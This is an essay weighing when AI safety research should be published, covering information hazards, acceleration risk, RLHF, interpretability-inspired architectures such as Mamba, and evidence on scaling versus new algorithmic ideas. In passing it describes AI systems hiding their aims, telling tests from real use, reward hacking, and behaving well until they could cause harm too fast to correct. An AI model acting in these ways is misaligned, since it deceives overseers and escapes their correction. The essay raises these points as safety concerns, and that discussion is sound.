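# Whether to Publish AI Safety Research When the Pathway to Advanced AI Is Uncertain

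## What does a safety researcher decide when deciding whether to publish?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, or to limit the harm those systems cause. Much of it involves finding out how AI systems work, and people who want more powerful systems can use that knowledge too. A result that helps make AI safe may also raise its capabilities (what it can do) and so leave less time for the rest of the safety work. Researchers therefore disagree about when to publish. The size of the danger depends partly on whether advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) will come from enlarging existing methods or needs a new idea, and nobody knows which.

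Suppose a researcher has a theory of how learning systems form goals. Developers train a neural network by adjusting the program's internal numbers until it does well on its training examples. They cannot easily tell whether it has ended up pursuing the goal they intended or another goal that did equally well in training. The theory predicts which goal it will pursue, so developers might use it to catch a system with the wrong goal before release, or to choose training data that avoids the problem. Publishing the theory would make these safety uses available, but readers might also use it to build systems that stick to one goal through weeks of work, a capability that companies would pay a great deal for.

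This researcher is invented, but MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) describes much the same position. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, the part of safety research that deals with what AI systems aim at. It hoped to understand "alignable optimization", roughly how a system can search hard for ways to reach a goal while people keep control over what the goal is.

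Such a theory could turn out like interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Developing it takes careful thought about rounding errors, and it doesn't make computers faster. MIRI would want a theory like that to spread as widely as possible. The theory could also turn out like probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI thought both outcomes were plausible, and found it very difficult to predict which other ideas an insight would lead to, perhaps five or ten years later.

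### Four dials

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the decision to publish, which people tend to discuss as a yes-or-no matter, into the content of a release, its timing and its distribution. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) had already listed options for each. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat publicity as part of distribution, but it works better as a fourth category because a researcher can decide it separately. For example, a researcher could post a full proof on a personal website without telling anyone, or send a two-page summary to every journalist in the country.

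A researcher can choose how much to share, from a bare idea to a finished product. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks the steps in between: a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, and source code. He reasons that the fewer details researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work. The researcher with the theory of goals could share the idea alone, or add the proof, a method for applying it to real networks, the code, or a model trained with it.

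For a theory, though, holding back the upper steps may achieve little. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. One of his examples is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that demonstrating that something is possible can help others replicate it. If the theory of goals is an idea of this kind, most of the risk lies in the first paragraph of the paper, and even announcing that the theory exists but will not be published reveals that such a theory is possible.

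The researcher also decides who receives the work. Ovadya and Whittlestone list alternatives to public access: the researcher can approve applicants case by case, an auditor can certify people or organisations as safe to receive material up to a given level, or research groups can form trusted communities with shared repositories. The forum post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues for taking this choice seriously even when the result is a technical advance in alignment, since the effect depends on who gets the idea and what they do with it. Steiner similarly argues in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) that whether a piece of research is good or bad on balance depends on its place in the research ecosystem that eventually produces superintelligent AI, not on the research alone. To decide, the researcher therefore has to know something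 about her readers as well as the theory.

A researcher has several options for when to publish. She can fix a release date in advance, or hold the result and reconsider at regular intervals, such as every two months. She can release in stages, starting with weaker versions, which suits a series of models better than a theory, although a theorist could publish a special case first. She can also wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same result, since withholding achieves less if someone else finds the result anyway. However, MIRI conceded that the later it released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it was that somebody would waste effort rediscovering it.

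Publicity matters because drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already in the open literature, by saving others the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, since a clumsy attempt signals that the idea is valuable. But publicity does some good. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that public concern about voice cloning may push technology platforms and telephone companies to build defences against it. A safety researcher who wants developers to adopt her method has a similar reason to publicize it.

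Selective release here means sharing a result with chosen people, in part, or after a delay, instead of publishing it in full at once. Full openness was never the norm in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few AI researchers always publish a fully runnable system, that researchers often leave out the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication, and that they promote some papers much more than others, frequently for practical or commercial reasons.

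Researchers decide how to release their work one paper at a time, but two results that look harmless separately can combine into something dangerous, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem. Release is also mostly irreversible. A researcher who withholds a theory can still publish it next year, but can't take it back once people have read it. Ovadya and Whittlestone also doubt that release is the most important decision, since researchers first choose what to study, and that choice may matter more.

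### Acceleration, hazards and differential progress

Acceleration risk is the danger that a publication brings powerful AI forward and leaves less time to make it safe. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives a reason why more openness in AI research generally could have this effect. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so they would gain less from more openness than other AI researchers would, and safety would fall behind in relative terms. He did not think the effect would be large, because he expected small increases in openness to change the speed of AI development only modestly. He wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not lead to too much openness of other kinds. Publishing work on the theory of goals may not meet that condition.

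Acceleration risk is one kind of information hazard, which Bostrom defined in a 2011 paper as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A risk can meet this definition however unlikely or minor the harm is, and Bostrom stresses that many such hazards are best ignored. Writers on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, shorten the term to "infohazard". Some of the posts listed on the forum's wiki page *Information Hazards* instead use "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who learns the information. A theory that speeds up AI would be an exfohazard because reading it does not harm the reader.

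Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities. If a result saves safety researchers two years of work and brings advanced AI six months closer, the world comes out ahead. If the same result brought advanced AI three years closer, the world would come out behind. The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends thinking this way about alignment techniques that build on existing AI methods. It argues that most of them shorten the time to advanced AI somewhat and improve the odds of success somewhat, and that sorting them into "safety" and "capabilities" ignores the ratio between those effects, which is what matters. Nobody can measure either effect precisely, but the concept still explains why a researcher might reasonably publish something she knows will help AI companies. It even leads some people to advance a capability on purpose. *Differential acceleration of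 alignment relevant capabilities* proposes making language models better at reasoning about questions that have no answer key, with philosophy as the standard example, in the belief that this would help safety work more than capabilities research.

### Why acceleration is different from misuse

Misuse occurs when a specific person uses a result to do harm, such as a fraudster who clones a woman's voice and calls her father for money. Acceleration can occur even when everyone involved means well. For example, a company might use the theory of goals to make its next model better at long tasks, then spend the revenue from that model on building a larger one, so that advanced AI arrives a year earlier than it would have.

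Bostrom drew a similar distinction between enemy hazards, where information strengthens an adversary, and development hazards, where progress in a field has bad consequences without any particular existing rivalry. The two distinctions match only loosely, because he also counts technologies that all sorts of people could abuse as development hazards. But acceleration is clearly a development hazard.

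Limiting the audience, content or timing of a release affects misuse and acceleration differently. Checking who is asking makes sense against misuse, and Ovadya and Whittlestone mention Synthesia, a synthetic-media company that worked only with clients it had vetted closely. Against acceleration, a check for bad intentions would let through the readers who could do most with the theory, well-funded AI developers with excellent reputations. Withholding code stops a fraudster who cannot program but only inconveniences a team of experts. In computer security, researchers delay disclosing a flaw until someone has had a chance to repair it, after which disclosure is fairly safe. No comparable repair makes a theory of goals safe to release, so a delay helps only by postponing what developers would build with it or by giving other safety work time to catch up.

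Most early writing on publication norms in AI concerned misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considers only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another's security. It expressly sets aside a "race to the bottom" on safety among competing groups without malicious intent, calling this problem real, important and urgent but beyond its scope. Ovadya and Whittlestone also focus on malicious actors. Hagendorff lists artificial general intelligence among his areas of concern, but he takes it as a fundamental premise that there will always be people with malign motives who exploit whatever is technically possible. These writers' list of release options is still the best available, and the following sections use it. Their advice on which option to choose is harder to apply here, because it was written to address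 misuse.

### Two pathways to advanced AI

The scaling pathway is the possibility that existing methods will lead to advanced AI, given more computing power, more data and incremental improvement. For example, a company might train larger and larger versions of the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, making many small refinements, until one can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MIRI considered this possibility in 2018, when it thought that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, might already be very close to producing general AI.

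The insight pathway is the possibility that advanced AI requires a theoretical idea or a type of algorithm that nobody has found yet. For example, larger networks might keep falling short in some respect until a small group finds a new way for machines to learn that makes existing computers sufficient. Bostrom describes a similar scenario, in which the hardware already exists and a final algorithmic invention sets off rapid progress. He thought it unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck.

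If advanced AI comes from scaling up existing methods, the safety results most likely to speed developers up are practical ones that make existing systems work better, and an abstract theory of goals may change little. If advanced AI requires a new insight, that theory could be the missing idea or lead someone to it, so publishing it carries a much larger risk of speeding developers up.

### A short chronology to 2020

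Bostrom's 2011 typology of information hazards included artificial intelligence as one entry among many. The argument about openness in AI picked up around the launch of OpenAI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, August 2016) reviewed a year of discussion about which parts of AI research should be open and which closed. By then, Bostrom (2016) had released *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a technical report, which the journal *Global Policy* published in May 2017.

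In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Brundage and colleagues asked the field to explore risk assessment before publication and sharing arrangements that favour safety and security. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, its newest language model, because it was concerned about malicious uses. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, some people supported the decision, but many prominent researchers openly criticised it, and one suggested it was either futile or a way to create hype. Ovadya and Whittlestone published their menu of release options in July 2019.

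## How can safety research speed up AI, and is a speed-up always harmful?

A safety paper speeds up AI only if somebody uses it or reacts to it in a way that leads to more powerful systems sooner. This can happen in at least five ways, and a paper that is harmless in one may be risky in another.

### From a safety result to a faster developer

Safety research can speed up AI most directly by making products work better. Safety researchers and paying customers both want a model to do what its user asks, so a method that helps with this can increase revenue. That revenue can then pay for a larger model, even if nobody has learned anything new about intelligence.

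A safety result can also help people design better systems. A researcher who works out why one kind of network succeeds at a task has often explained why a rival design fails at it, which gives engineers a starting point for improvements. A tool that could reliably show whether a network has learned a particular concept would also reduce the trial and error needed to teach it that concept.

Safety researchers can also speed up AI by proving that something is possible, as they do whenever their tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). People who had underestimated the models may invest more, he argues, and a clear account of what models do badly may show researchers what to fix. He doubts that the effect is large, partly because several people tend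 to find the same trick at about the same time. For example, "chain of thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, was discovered independently several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Publishing a striking result can also draw people and investors into the field, even if they don't understand the result. Christiano expects each new burst of enthusiasm to matter less than the last, because the keenest developers are already pushing hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff.

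Finally, a partial solution can give developers false confidence. Suppose a safety group publishes a test for models that hide their aims. A developer might train its models until they pass, end up with models that are merely good at passing it, and release them with less caution than before. The test would have removed a reason to wait without making AI more capable. Christiano describes a similar failure, in which developers wrongly believe that their systems can't tell a test from the real world, and so conclude their precautions are adequate.

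### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that ended up in products. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as a list on a web page would. Developers would like to reward it for good answers, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* explains the method as a response to this difficulty, in which developers train a system to learn the reward function.

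To do this, they ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, if two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Once the predictions fit the recorded choices well, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty when the language model's outputs become very different from the original model's, because otherwise it tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

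Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published that January, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, defends his decision to do that work. He thinks the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people, perhaps with help from AI, judge a model's actions by their expected consequences, and then train the model to take the actions they rate highly. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, perhaps fatally, because people find it hard to judge consequences and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. But he argues that if some version of this strategy is the best hope, researchers need the basic technique working before they can study how it breaks. He claims only that RLHF research aimed at real alignment problems can be good on balance, not that all of it is.

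On acceleration, he argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought companies could get nearly as far with imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and could fix the obvious problems with cruder methods.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic credited most of that to RLHF because, in the critic's view, ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in little else. The comparison is weak evidence because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a free chat page that anyone could open. Nobody has shown how much each contributed to its success.

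The early safety researchers may not have caused the race, even if the critic is right about ChatGPT. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning. Another commenter on the same post expects that he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and developed RLHF or something equally good. If so, the safety researchers made the $10 billion investment happen sooner, and its full size is the wrong measure of their effect.

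However, if product teams would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers could have left it to them and worked on the problems that RLHF doesn't solve. Christiano's defence therefore works only if early RLHF work helped safety in ways that a later commercial version would not have. This is a narrower claim than that RLHF was coming anyway, but it could well be true, because people who want to study how a technique fails benefit from having it early.

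Safety research clearly contributed to a commercially important product, because developers built the method into it. The evidence that advanced AI will arrive sooner as a result is weak, since it rests on one commenter's guess about money and another's about what Schulman would have done.

### Interpretability and the price of success

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by looking inside it. In mechanistic interpretability, they aim to reverse engineer the computations in detail. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, presents this as one possible way to address safety problems. Researchers might be able to find a model's aims in its internals even when its answers conceal them.

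Much of the case for publishing this work is the ordinary case for open science. Alignment is probably hard, and researchers need to read each other's results to combine them. Newcomers without contacts in the field depend on public papers to learn and to get hired. Researchers check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. Interpretability is also less speculative than much of safety research and fits into academic conferences, so publishing can draw in academics who would otherwise work on capabilities. Because few people work on it, a good paper may add a lot to safety research but little to the much larger capabilities effort.

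One argument against publishing is that most people who read machine-learning papers care more about making systems perform well than about alignment. A few findings also do most of the good and most of the harm, so a researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about what will happen with a major one. For example, neural networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which is called superposition. A full explanation of superposition might make models far easier to understand, but it might also show developers how to run them on a tenth of the computing power.

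That is a reason to judge each project separately. A discovery about how networks work in general carries the most risk. A method for detecting one particular thing inside a model carries less, and another example of a familiar mechanism carries hardly any.

Some alignment researchers think this sorting will stop working if the field succeeds. They think interpretability has done little for capabilities only because it still explains too little about how networks work. Ruling out deception, in their view, would require understanding a network well enough to write an equally good program by hand, such as one that plays Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo without using a neural network. Anyone who understood networks that well could probably improve them too, since engineers found present designs largely by guesswork and there is little reason to think those designs are near the limit. So the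 lack of harm so far is not reassuring, because the understanding needed for safety would probably also speed up capabilities.

This seems right for the ambitious aim of understanding a whole network, but too strong for all useful interpretability work. A detector for one kind of deception could help even if we didn't understand the rest of the model. Many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse.

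People also disagree about how interpretability would succeed. If it needs only one great insight, a small trusted group might manage without publishing. Secrecy would do much more harm if interpretability improves as most software does, through thousands of users who complain, fix things and add features. Someone who holds this second view might accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let every developer look inside its models. Sceptics answer that people can understand every component and still not understand an AI built from them.

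### From induction heads to new architectures

The standard example of interpretability helping capabilities begins with the induction-heads paper. Most language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, compares each token (a word or fragment of a word) with all the earlier ones. This works well, but it takes much more computation as texts get longer, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. An induction head is a small part of the attention mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, it predicts B. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head would help the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears.

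*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in its input. It reported strong causal evidence for small attention-only models but only correlations for larger ones, and described the evidence for the general hypothesis as preliminary and indirect.

State space models are an alternative to attention that needs less computation. They read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. If x is the current input and h the summary, each step computes h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t) and then the output y(t) = C·h(t), where A, B and C are matrices learned in training. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, but the model loses whatever the summary leaves out. These models did worse than transformers on language.

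Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They gave small models two artificial tests. In the induction-head test, a model sees a string of symbols and must recall which one followed a special marker. In the associative-recall test, it sees a series of pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and must give the number paired with one of the letters. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly. The researchers concluded that these models could not remember what came after an event or compare distant parts of a text, so they designed a new layer, H3, to do both. They also trained larger versions on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

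| Model | Induction head (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with transformers. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 for the rest did better still, at 19.6, but Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8. Once a model had some attention, the layer inspired by interpretability made little difference, at least at this size of about 125 million parameters.

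Fu and colleagues' paper supports the claimed link. They took their tests from work that proposed these tests as the basis of learning from context, and cited the induction-heads paper for the claim that they matter. But they also say that linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less compute, loosely inspired their layer and was the source of its multiplications. The tests were not new either. *Zoology* (2023) traces associative recall back to neural-network research of 1969, and lists papers from 2014 to 2017 that used a version very similar to the modern one. The induction-heads paper may have persuaded the designers that an old test mattered for language, but the test was already available.

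Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) say in *Hyena Hierarchy* that they used tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to identify which properties of attention a substitute that needs less computation should have. Their design, which generalises H3, matched a transformer of 335 million parameters on a standard text collection with 20% less computation. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, drew intuition from the induction-heads task and from one in which a model must copy some symbols and ignore others. Earlier state space models fail the copying task because A, B and C don't change with the input, so the models can't select which symbols to keep. Gu and Dao let B, C and the step size depend on the current input, and built their network's basic block partly from H3.

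It is harder now than in 2023 to defend interpretability by saying that no design it inspired has contributed to a leading model. NVIDIA (2025) built its Nemotron 3 models largely out of layers of Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, with only a few attention layers. It reports that the smallest generates text 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a transformer of similar size, although the two models also differ in other ways. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines four large families of hybrid models, two of which, Nemotron-H and Zamba2, also use Mamba-2. The other two, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, use forms of linear attention. Researchers had introduced linear attention by 2020, two years before the induction-heads paper, so developers had more than one way to build efficient hybrid models.

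*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the same link in the field's favour, as an answer to the complaint that interpretability never improves anything. The designers say in their architecture papers that interpretability contributed, which is better causal evidence than anybody has for the effect of RLHF on the race between companies. It is unclear how much it contributed. An old test could have exposed the same weakness, the quadratic growth of attention's computation gave every developer a reason to look for a substitute, and nobody has estimated how much later Mamba would have appeared without the induction-heads paper.

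### Nielsen's argument against alignment as a goal

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Nielsen thinks its basic danger is the power it would give to anyone who used it, including the power to find a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity. Most discussion of ASI's dangers instead concerns systems that escape human control.

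His argument depends on two claims. The first is that deep understanding of the world can't be separated into safe and dangerous parts. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, much of modern medicine and nuclear weapons, so an AI that is very good at finding useful truths will also find dangerous ones. The second is that alignment is unstable. Armies, open-source groups and people who prize unrestricted inquiry will want different limits from those in consumer products, and they can reuse the techniques behind "safe" models to build less safe ones more cheaply. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

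RLHF is an example of how such reuse could work. It trains a model towards whatever the raters prefer, so a group that wants a model with no limits can hire different raters. The distinction between misuse and acceleration starts to blur here, because the same publication makes powerful systems arrive sooner and makes them easier to use for harm.

The best reply is that people will need aligned AI to defend themselves. Nielsen considers that humanity might cope by screening orders for synthetic DNA, policing dangerous groups and using superintelligence for defence. Using superintelligence this way requires systems that do what the defenders intend. If companies will build superintelligence whether or not alignment researchers publish, withholding alignment work would leave the world with the same dangerous technologies and less control over the systems that could protect against them. Nielsen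 thinks responding to problems as they appear will work well in the short term, but he doubts that it will last, because superintelligence may improve faster than institutions can adapt.

Nielsen still has a good case that alignment isn't enough, but a weaker case that most alignment work does harm. His argument is strongest against work that mainly makes products more useful, and weaker against work on controlling systems that somebody will build anyway. Estimating how much work falls into each group requires guessing what companies would have done otherwise, which is also why the RLHF dispute was so hard to settle.

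### When a speed-up might be worth having

Extra staff and money can't fully make up for the time lost to acceleration, because some work has to happen in order: a theorist finishes a theory, others test it, developers adopt it, and governments write rules that account for it. In 2026 some AI developers and some of their staff called for the industry to pace development, which shows that people with a commercial interest in speed also consider lost time a serious harm. But these calls were about the pace of the whole industry, and they aren't evidence of how much safety papers contribute to it.

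Christiano argues that slower progress later can offset time lost to a speed-up now. His example is the language-model agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan a task and carry it out. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents. If they kept neglecting agents and then noticed how well agents could work, small investments would produce a sudden jump in capabilities. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. Improving agents early would use up the easy gains, so later progress would be slower.

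He roughly estimated that speeding AI up by one day through better agents might slow it by half a day later, although he could accept figures from zero to 0.9. A later day is also worth more, because researchers will have dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention. For technical safety work, he guessed that a later day was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and often much more. If later progress slows by a fraction r of a day for each day of speed-up, and each later day is worth v times as much, the speed-up is a net benefit when r × v is greater than 1. His central figures of 0.5 and 2 give exactly 1, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent. He thought v was higher for policy work, which would make the speed-up beneficial on balance. He strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety, since companies would do that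 work anyway.

Christiano observes that the average value of r over all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding everything up by one day just brings everything forward by one day. Only neglected areas can give time back. A safety researcher who wants to rely on this argument therefore has to show that developers are neglecting the area now and would pick up the gains quickly once they noticed. Christiano thinks the past decade of AI is evidence against the opposite view, held by some people, that momentum makes acceleration today cause more acceleration tomorrow, but he admits that the question isn't straightforward.

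Christiano's case for sharing information about what models can do depends less on this arithmetic. He wanted ARC Evals, a group that tests whether models are becoming dangerous, to publish its tasks and results, including details that might slightly improve agents. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on precautions such as security, and governments respond mostly to capabilities they can see. The people advancing AI fastest already know their models well, so published tests mainly inform everyone else. He put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, but called this a wild guess.

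Developers now train models to act as agents directly, which weakens his argument that faster progress on agents would itself be safer. He thought agents were unusually safe because people would build them out of steps they could understand, and he had not yet seen serious signs of reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. NVIDIA, for example, used reinforcement learning to train Nemotron 3 on many tasks at once, including multi-step tool use, and reports that this was less prone to reward hacking than its earlier approach of training in stages. The case for publishing test results is mostly unaffected, since accurate measurements are more valuable when systems are harder to understand.

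Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that some gains in capability help safety research. This matters more as researchers hand over more of their work to AI. When an AI writes plausible but mistaken arguments, a capabilities team can run the proposed change and see whether the model improves, so the mistakes are only a nuisance. In alignment they could do lasting damage, because a bad argument about a future AI might go uncorrected for years if nobody can test it yet. Making AI better at noticing its own mistakes could therefore help safety researchers more than capabilities researchers. The proposal to improve reasoning on questions without an answer key, discussed earlier as an example of differential progress, has a similar aim.

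Capabilities researchers also want an AI that notices its mistakes, and almost anyone can claim that their work helps safety more than capabilities. *A note about differential technological development* discusses researchers who defend their work this way, and a commenter there points out how few checks there are on such claims. Most of the ways a piece of research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a clever person can argue that it is helpful or harmful overall, and people want to believe that their own work does good. A researcher who thinks her capability gain helps safety overall could reasonably ask for a second opinion from someone who would lose nothing if she dropped the project.

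## Does AI progress come from scaling or from new ideas?

AI progress so far has come from both scaling and new ideas. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, and developers have also found better ways to use them. To assign a probability to each pathway, a researcher needs to know how much scaling and new ideas have each contributed. She also has to judge whether the methods that have worked so far will keep working until AI can do most intellectual work, which she can't determine from past progress.

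### The capability trend

Any single benchmark (a standard test) is a poor guide to long-run progress, because the best models soon score close to full marks on it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model of capability C scores 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many of the models had been tested on some of the same benchmarks, so the researchers could estimate all these values together and compare even models that had no benchmark in common.

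The research institute Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI's abilities, Epoch sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress sped up in about April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69.

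Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues cite work by Kwa and colleagues in which the time horizon doubled every seven months and then, from 2024, about every four. The two measures are strongly correlated, with the capability score accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

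These figures run to late 2025 and show no sign of a plateau. They support the scaling pathway, but less strongly than they appear to. The index has no threshold for advanced AI. Its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out much useful work, so scores could keep rising while AI still lacks a skill that nobody tests. Even if existing methods eventually stall, they may well produce steady gains for years first.

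Suppose a researcher starts at 50% that existing methods are enough to reach advanced AI and 50% that new ideas are needed. She thinks another year of steady gains is 95% likely if existing methods are enough and 80% likely if they aren't. After seeing such a year, she should be about 54% confident that existing methods are enough. After five such years, if she kept the same estimates, she should be about 70% confident.

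Some people think she should start much lower. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 forum post, puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that language models lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human ability). It argues that saying so amounts to claiming that people have essentially found the general theory of cognition. But people often build things before they have a theory of them, and evolution produced brains without one.

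The trend also reflects more than scaling. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power in the first stage of training. The scaling pathway allows for incremental improvements, and people can reasonably disagree about whether reasoning was one of these or a new idea. Even if it was a new idea, developers found it without much delay.

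### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure improvement in methods by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when the same result takes less computation. If a given level of capability took 100 units of computation last year and takes 25 this year, efficiency has improved fourfold.

Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to estimate how much methods improve each year. To isolate the effect of computing power, they first compared models within families that a developer had built with one recipe at several sizes. Their equation is C = k·log F + b, where C is capability, F is the amount of computation used in training, k is how fast capability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the method. For three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor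 of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gives a factor of 20, and the researchers don't know why the two differ. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through the models that each reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The typical line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The author expected about a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

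A commenter on the forum version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computing, so almost any later model looks like a great advance by comparison. That seems a good reason not to use the 60-fold figure to measure new ideas. The figure may still fairly describe how quickly others catch up with a leading developer that used computing inefficiently.

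In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveys estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He says this guess might change from day to day.

### Few ideas, much computing and better data

In choosing between the pathways, the source of these gains matters more than their speed. A long stream of small inventions would fit the scaling pathway, because companies could expect it to continue. But if most of the gains came from a few large ideas, the next one might matter a great deal.

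In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this progress by training small networks with and without particular improvements. They started from the LSTM, the kind of network commonly used for language before the transformer. All the improvements they tested, including the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold improvement at the smallest scale. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the improvement between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

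Most of the gap closes once the calculation accounts for scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and kept growing when the researchers extended the curves to 2023 computing budgets. At those budgets, moving from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A 2022 correction to how developers divide a budget between larger networks and more text gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold. Measured by logarithms, which suit gains that multiply, the two changes that depend on scale (the move to transformers and the 2022 correction) account for 88% of the total.

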